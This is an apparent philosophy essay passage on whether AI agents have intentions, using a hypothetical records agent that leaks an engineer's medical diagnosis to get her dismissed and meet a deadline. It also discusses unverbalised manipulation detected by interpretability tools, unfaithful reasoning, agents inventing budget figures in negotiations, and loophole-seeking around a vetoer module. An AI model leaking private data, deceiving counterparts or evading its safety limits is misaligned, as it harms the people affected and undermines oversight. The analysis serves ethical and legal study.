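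A model can also leave out things it is able to report. In safety tests, the lens found words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" when the model's output contained no such reasoning. When Claude played a character other than itself, the lens found "fictional", which might help show whether an agent that threatens someone is treating the situation as a story. But the lens mostly picks out single words, and a list containing "engineer", "dismissed" and "approval" would not show whether the dismissal was a means of getting the approval or a side effect.

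Gurnee and colleagues also trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even in uninterrupted conversations, and removing the new states created by the training largely reversed the improvement. So what a model is disposed to say about its conduct can help shape that conduct, as practical knowledge requires.

### Reading a list or watching oneself

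Anscombe holds that practical knowledge doesn't come from observing oneself, but a model that checks an earlier state to decide whether it meant a word seems to be observing itself. Llama's check looks particularly like the detective's work because the model can make it after the answer is complete and only when it has to give a report.

A defender could reply that Anscombe's shopper may read his own list. Llama's stored topic is evidence of what the model was going to write, but it also helps determine what the model writes. If the model uses that same state to report what it was doing, it is reading a plan that guided it, which is compatible with practical knowledge.

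This reply doesn't cover the planted "bread". The experimenter wrote the word, so the planted state had no part in producing it, but the model wrongly concluded from the match between them that it had written the word itself. A shopper would make the same error if he found "butter" on a forged list and concluded that he had meant to buy the butter someone slipped into his basket. Claude's usual answer, that the word was an accident, is more promising. It treats the mismatch as a mistake in what was said, just as a shopper who buys something that isn't on his list has made a mistake in what he bought. But Anthropic trains its models to resist words that users falsely attribute to them, so the answer may come more from that training than from any knowledge of what the model was doing.

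In the variant of the records case, the agent also foresees the engineer's dismissal but doesn't intend it in the sense that the means principle requires. If the agent decided whether it had intended an outcome by checking whether it had represented that outcome beforehand, it would wrongly claim to have intended her dismissal.

Researchers could ask the agent in both versions whether it meant to get her dismissed. An agent with practical knowledge should say yes only in the main case. Researchers could then swap the stored plans between the two versions, as G. and Lindsey swapped topics, and see whether the answers switched too. G. and Lindsey tested simple prompts rather than long agent tasks, so their results don't show whether a model can report an aim it has pursued over many steps.

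### Human errors about reasons

People are often wrong about their reasons too. Lederman and Mahowald compare their models with the people whom the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, who can tell that something has affected them but make up what it was. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right. None gave its position as a reason, and almost all denied that it had mattered. Yet they chose the stockings intentionally, so a model's false explanation doesn't by itself show that the model had no aim.

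But the shoppers were wrong about a cause of their choice, and Anscombe's question "Why?" is about reasons for acting. Position was not their reason. They knew that they were choosing a pair of stockings and that they wanted the best one. Some of the results with hints are similar, since the order of the options can influence a model without being a reason for its answer. In the trigonometry problem, however, the model misdescribed what it was doing, because it was working backwards from 4 while its written reasoning presented a calculation that led forwards to 4. The stocking study is not evidence that people commonly make that mistake.

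The comparison with people also removes an objection, but it isn't evidence that models know their own aims. People sometimes misreport their aims, but they are usually right, as when someone says she is going upstairs to get her camera. Researchers could test whether models are usually right too by asking agents for their aims before they act, hiding the answers from them, and recording how often they do what they said.

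## What follows for constraints if a system has no intentions

Suppose researchers concluded from all these tests that the records agent had no intentions, or only some features of them. The engineer would still have lost her job because her dismissal helped to meet a deadline. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about what follows. Some place such systems outside moral constraints. Others would apply the constraints to the people behind them, build limits into their design, or treat them for some purposes as if they had intentions.

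### A machine outside the rule

In *When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing* (2017), a chapter in an Oxford University Press collection, Talbot, Jenkins and Purves argue that an ethics for robots should be consequentialist, meaning that it should judge what robots do only by the results. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Robot Ethics 2.0*, a review of the collection, summarises their reasoning, which seems to need three premises:

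1. Constraints apply only to moral agents.
2. Robots are not moral agents.
3. If constraints don't apply to something, only results matter in deciding what it should do.

This wouldn't justify the email in the original case, since a person's job matters more than a Friday deadline. But suppose the old system will fail on Saturday, and five other employees will then lose their jobs because nobody can renew their work permits. If the means principle is right, a clerk who leaked the diagnosis to save those five jobs would probably wrong the engineer. On the consequentialist view, the software agent should leak it.

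Talbot, Jenkins and Purves deny that people may therefore build such an agent. People are moral agents, so constraints still apply to what they create. It might be better for a landslide to crush one house than five, but that doesn't give anyone permission to cause a landslide.

The premise that only results matter for a machine also needs qualifying, because if the agent has no duties, it has no duty to produce the best results either. "The agent should send the email" can then mean only that it would be better if it did, as when someone says the rain should hold off until evening. Constraints still apply to the person who has to decide whether to act on that judgement.

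The premise that constraints apply only to moral agents is most plausible on theories that require each person to keep her own conduct free of evil. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides these theories into those about intentions, those about actions and those about both. A rule about actions forbids killing whether or not the killer intends the death, but on this view a killing still has to begin with an act of will, so a system with no mental states can't kill anyone in the relevant sense. Someone who rejects the premise could base constraints on victims' rights instead, but would then have to explain why people have rights against software and not against landslides.

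Other philosophers think robots can be moral agents. Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, argues that a robot can be one without being a person. Among other things, it must be significantly independent of its programmers and operators, and it must behave in ways that people can explain only by ascribing to it some "intention" to do good or harm. *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots* uses a thinner conception of moral agency, based on the moral effects of a robot's behaviour and its conformity to moral norms rather than on the robot's psychology.

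Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, thinks conceptions of this kind are too broad. A malarial mosquito responds to its surroundings, acts by itself, adapts and causes terrible harm, but it does nothing immoral when it bites a sleeping child. Another proposal requires internal states that serve as the system's own reasons and cause its actions. Porter replies that those reasons might not concern people, for example when an agent aims only to change a database entry.

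A machine could have intentions and still not be a moral agent, as a cat can intend to catch a bird without breaking a moral rule. Porter believes that no current system is a moral agent, but that a future system might become one if it learned to act out of regard for others. Evidence that the records agent intended the dismissal would therefore not be enough to refute Talbot, Jenkins and Purves.

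### The people behind the machine

The company that deployed the agent might say that it didn't get the engineer dismissed, but only set up the agent that did. Some theories of constraints allow a similar defence. The encyclopedia describes a view on which a woman may drive terrorists to a place where they can kill a policeman, if they will otherwise kill her family, because she only enables the killing and the terrorists cause it. On this view, she may not kill the policeman herself, even to save her family.

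A company can't claim that its software's own choice separates the company from the harm while also claiming that the software is not an agent and so is not subject to any constraint. The first claim is a defence only if another agent, here the software, commits the wrong.

If the constraint applies to people, their intentions matter. Suppose a director wants the engineer out of the way so that her deputy will approve the move. He starts the agent because he knows it will send her diagnosis to her manager. He is using her, and the software is his instrument, as the bomb is the terror bomber's. If the software were also a moral agent, he would still be responsible. Porter points out that a person who knowingly carries out a wrongful order shares responsibility with whoever gave it.

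A project manager might instead know from trial runs that the agent will leak the diagnosis, but start it only because he needs the records by Friday. He has nothing against the engineer and would be glad if the agent found another way. But his plan works only if she is dismissed, so he isn't quite like the tactical bomber, whose raid would succeed even if the neighbours survived. He is closer to Kamm's host, who relies on her friends' feeling indebted without trying to make them feel it. If he would forward the diagnosis himself when the agent failed, he is aiming at the dismissal. If he would miss the deadline instead, a rule about intentions might excuse him, but a rule about the engineer's rights would not. In the variant, where the new system exposes everyone's medical records, the same manager foresees her dismissal as an ordinary side effect, so he needs only to have a proportionate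 reason and to lack a less harmful option.

In a third case, nobody at the company knows about the engineer's illness. They know only that agents of this type sometimes choose harmful means when something blocks them. Suppose the agent harms someone to get past an obstacle in one run out of a thousand, and the company starts 20,000 runs a month. It should expect about 20 victims a month, and the chance of having none is about two in a billion. Yet nobody there intends to harm any of them, and the managers would prefer the agent to stop and ask for help.

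If the agent has no intentions either, nobody intends the harm that occurs. If 20 employees had leaked their colleagues' secrets on their own initiative, each would have broken the means principle, but nobody has broken it here, provided that the principle is about intentions.

Porter argues that people can be responsible even for harms they neither controlled nor foresaw, because they chose to delegate the task. These people include those who hand over the task on the spot and those who designed, constrained and approved the system. In one example, an autonomous missile destroys a terrorist group's munitions factory, and the debris contaminates a village's only source of clean water. The people who delegated to the missile are blameworthy if they were negligent, if they left moral values out of their risk assessment, or if the missile's purpose did not justify the risk.

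Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, reach a similar conclusion about criminal law. They recommend asking whether the people who released a system were reckless, meaning they consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk. As evidence accumulates that agents work around obstacles to their goals, companies will find it harder to call the results accidents. Courts may also treat a company that deliberately refuses to test a system as if it knew what a test would have revealed.

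These approaches identify people to blame, but they blame those people for putting others at risk, not for using them. Suppose two software agents each cause 20 people to lose their jobs every month. One exposes the secrets of people who block its tasks. The other has a fault that leaks secrets at random, which doesn't help it complete its tasks. The companies that deploy them both aim to get the work done. If only the companies' aims matter, deploying the first agent is no worse than deploying the second.

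Someone who thinks it is worse has to extend the means principle to forbid people from delegating tasks to a system they know is likely to use others, even if they don't intend it to. There is good reason to do so, because otherwise a company could replace a clerk with a program and benefit from conduct it could not permissibly have asked of the clerk. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, defend a related legal principle, that people should generally not be able to reduce their duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human one.

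### A limit on using people

In *Designing robots that do no harm*, Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023) distinguish questions about the effects and uses of robots from questions about which rules robots should follow. A limit on using people could be one of those rules. Since some versions of the means principle do not refer to intention, engineers could state the limit in causal terms. The system would have to reject any plan that achieves its goal through harm to a person who has not agreed to it.

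A simple measure of how far a plan relies on harming someone would be:

reliance = P(goal | plan) − P(goal | plan, with the harm to her prevented)

In the main records case, the agent is certain to meet its goal if it sends the email, and has no chance if something prevents the dismissal. The reliance is 1 − 0 = 1. In the variant, the move would succeed just as well if the engineer kept her job, so the reliance is 1 − 1 = 0. If she had a 10% chance of changing her mind unprompted in the main case, the reliance would be 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Unlike the fixed-outcome test, this calculation doesn't require knowing what the agent would have chosen in other circumstances. A separate program could do it with the agent's plan and a good model of the office.

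But this measure would flag many innocent plans. A sales agent can win a contract only if a rival company loses it, and reporting an embezzler protects a charity only if the charity removes him. Designers would therefore need to specify which harms people have a right not to suffer, and that is much of what moral philosophers disagree about. The measure would also miss harms that the model leaves out, such as when it represents the dismissal only as a change to a list of approvers.

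*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) describes an architecture that could enforce such a limit, although the paper's own examples concern acts such as killing. One module, the maximiser, proposes the acts with the highest expected reward. It can affect the world only through a second module, the vetoer, which developers train to reject acts with unacceptable risks. The maximiser then learns to propose acts that the vetoer will accept.

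Barrington warns that such a system will look for loopholes. If it were banned from killing, for example, it might make people so miserable that they take their own lives. If the vetoer stopped the records agent from leaking the diagnosis, the agent might give the engineer so much work that she resigned.

His main argument for absolute limits concerns misalignment, when a system behaves in ways people do not want. Suppose developers think there is a one-in-a-million chance that they would want their system to kill millions of innocent people, and a one-in-a-hundred chance that a faulty system would try to do so anyway. If the system does try, the cause is about 10,000 times more likely to be a fault than a correct decision. A ban is therefore very unlikely to prevent anything the developers want.

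The argument is weaker for smaller harms. A charity may well want its agent to report an embezzler in order to have him dismissed, so a plan that depends on someone losing their job is not strong evidence of a fault. The argument supports absolute limits on the gravest ways of using people, but for lesser ones it might be better to require human approval.

Barrington also discusses beings that might turn resources into wellbeing far more efficiently than humans do. If the resources that keep a hundred humans happy could make a million such beings ten times happier, a system that maximised wellbeing might replace humanity. A limit on using people that only prohibited taking advantage of their presence would permit this, because the new beings would have done just as well if humans had never existed. Designers also need to word the limit to cover removing people who are in the way, as in the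 engineer's case.

Absolute limits also need an allowance for risk, because a ban on any chance of killing would forbid people to drive. Barrington proposes estimating the expected wrongdoing of an act and then rounding the result. Suppose each death counts as 1, and the system rounds to the nearest 0.1. A 1% chance of killing one person comes to 0.01, which rounds to 0, so a good enough reason can justify it. A 1% chance of killing a thousand people comes to 10, so the ban applies. If the system instead rounded the 1% probability to zero, it would ignore both risks.

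This rule has a strange consequence. In Barrington's example, Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber with one of its 100 chambers loaded. If the loaded chamber comes up, firing will kill her but save many other people. Otherwise, firing will only frighten her. The risk of killing her rounds to zero, so if enough lives are at stake, Ronnie should fire. But if he knew whether the next chamber was loaded, he should not fire in either case, because he would be certain to kill her or would frighten her for nothing.

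Barrington finds this plausible by an absolutist's standards, but it could give a machine a bad incentive. Ronnie can expect better results if he doesn't look at the chamber, since looking would always stop him from firing. A system with the same rule might have reason to avoid finding out whom its plans would hurt, unless its designers also required it to check.

Small risks can also add up. Barrington suggests letting an agent take less risk if it has already taken some. But at the company with 20,000 monthly runs, the expected number of victims in each run is 0.001, which rounds to zero. The system would have to add up the risks across all its runs to account for the 20 people it was likely to harm each month.

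Barrington argues that an agent with absolute limits does not fail by its own standards when it refuses to break a duty, though critics might call it irrational for sometimes knowingly accepting a worse outcome. Training would not necessarily remove the limits either, because developers can penalise a system for taking forbidden risks even when the outcome is good. For example, they could penalise a medical system for prescribing a painkiller with a 50% chance of killing the patient, even if it cured the patient's headache.

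*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws, since these agents can increasingly do things that would be illegal for a human. A law against disclosing medical information might stop the records agent without any theory of what it means to use someone. Other laws apply only if a person acted with a certain intention, so designers would need a substitute for intention.

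### A legal substitute for intention

Ayres and Balkin hold that current AI programs lack intentions in the human sense, and worry that companies could escape liability as a result. They recommend treating programs as risky agents that act for people, and judging those people by objective standards, such as reasonable care, regardless of what anyone intended. If a language model invents a list of crimes and attributes them to a real person, a court should ask whether the designers took reasonable care, as it would with a defective product, rather than whether the model knew that the list was false.

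Where a law does require an intention, Ayres and Balkin think courts should presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. This may be a good way to assign liability, but like oblique intent, it can't serve as a test for the means principle, because the engineer's dismissal is foreseeable in both versions of the records case.

Ayres and Balkin's argument for stricter standards may still have a moral counterpart. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove that a person accused of making online threats understood that he was frightening people. Otherwise, people might avoid lawful speech for fear of a mistaken conviction. Ayres and Balkin point out that programs have no such freedom to protect. Similarly, morality may give people some latitude to cause harm as a side effect because they could hardly live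 their own lives without it. A machine has no such life. But people who rely on machines also benefit when the machines have that latitude. For example, an agent organising an evacuation may need to close a road even though it predicts that shops there will lose money.

Gervais and Nay agree that people should bear the liability, but they think the law can treat some of what AI agents do as intentional. In their view, legal intent has never been simply a matter of someone's mental state. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man said he was joking when he signed an agreement to sell his farm, but the court enforced it because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously. Courts also convict corporations, even though corporations have no minds.

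Gervais and Nay tested whether AI agents behave in ways that courts treat as signs of intention. In 50 trials, an agent had to build a working server while the researchers introduced four types of problem, including missing files and corrupted settings. The agent never swapped its objective for an easier one. It succeeded most often when all four types occurred together, apparently because this forced it to find a completely new approach. The researchers also ran 100 simulated negotiations between two agents over a software licence, and all of them ended in agreement. The agents made up budget limits and costs that their instructions did not mention.

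The server trials are good evidence that the agent's goal guided its behaviour, but the two bombers could be equally persistent. The invented budgets are more relevant, because a lie about a budget works by changing what the other side believes. But the other side was another AI agent. The reported measurements also don't cover whether an agent stopped lying once it was sure of the concession it wanted, so the lies might reflect how people in the training text usually negotiate.

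Gervais and Nay propose that courts consider five factors:

- how independently the system acts;
- how persistently it pursues its objective;
- whether its design encourages people to rely on it;
- how hard its behaviour is to explain;
- how risky or vulnerable the setting is.

Only independence and persistence are evidence of what a system is aiming at. Gervais and Nay include opacity because victims could otherwise struggle to prove anything against a company whose system nobody understands. That is a sensible reason to make the company pay, but hard-to-explain behaviour does not make a system more likely to have an aim.

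They also accept that the same system could count as having intent in a civil case but not in a criminal one. They refuse to attribute criminal intent to the AI itself because nobody can punish, deter or shame it, and the burden would fall on its developer or deployer anyway. The law can vary its standard because it uses intent for several purposes. But whether the agent used the engineer as a means should not depend on which type of court hears her case.

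Guidance with foresight would be a better substitute for intention in the means principle, since it requires the agent to steer towards involving the engineer while predicting that this will harm her. Whether this is enough depends on what she can complain about.

If she believes that a colleague sent the email and then learns that software sent it, she no longer has reason to feel betrayed by the colleague. But she can still object that she lost her job because losing it was useful. If she had approved the move, the software would have left her alone, and if the first email had failed, it would have tried something else. Neither is true of a landslide that crushes her house. Her complaint is about how her loss was related to the goal, so it could still hold even if the software had no mind.

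A defender of the traditional principle can reply that a loss can be useful even if no one has wronged the person who suffers it. Quinn objects to the presumption that people are available for the agent's purposes, and software without a mind presumes nothing. The engineer might attribute that presumption to the people who set the goal and let the software pursue it by any means that worked. This is most convincing if they knew what the software was likely to do. If they had no reason to expect what it did, she has to rely on the view that people can have a right not to be used even by something that has no attitude towards them.

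On either view, the engineer also needs someone who can answer her complaint. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a summary of research by Shruti Rajagopalan on how the law has dealt with nonhuman persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. These nonhuman persons have always acted through human officeholders, who can be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. AI agents have no legal status of their own, and sometimes no identifiable human is responsible for them. If nobody could find out who was running the records agent, the engineer might have a real complaint about how it had used her but nobody to answer it.
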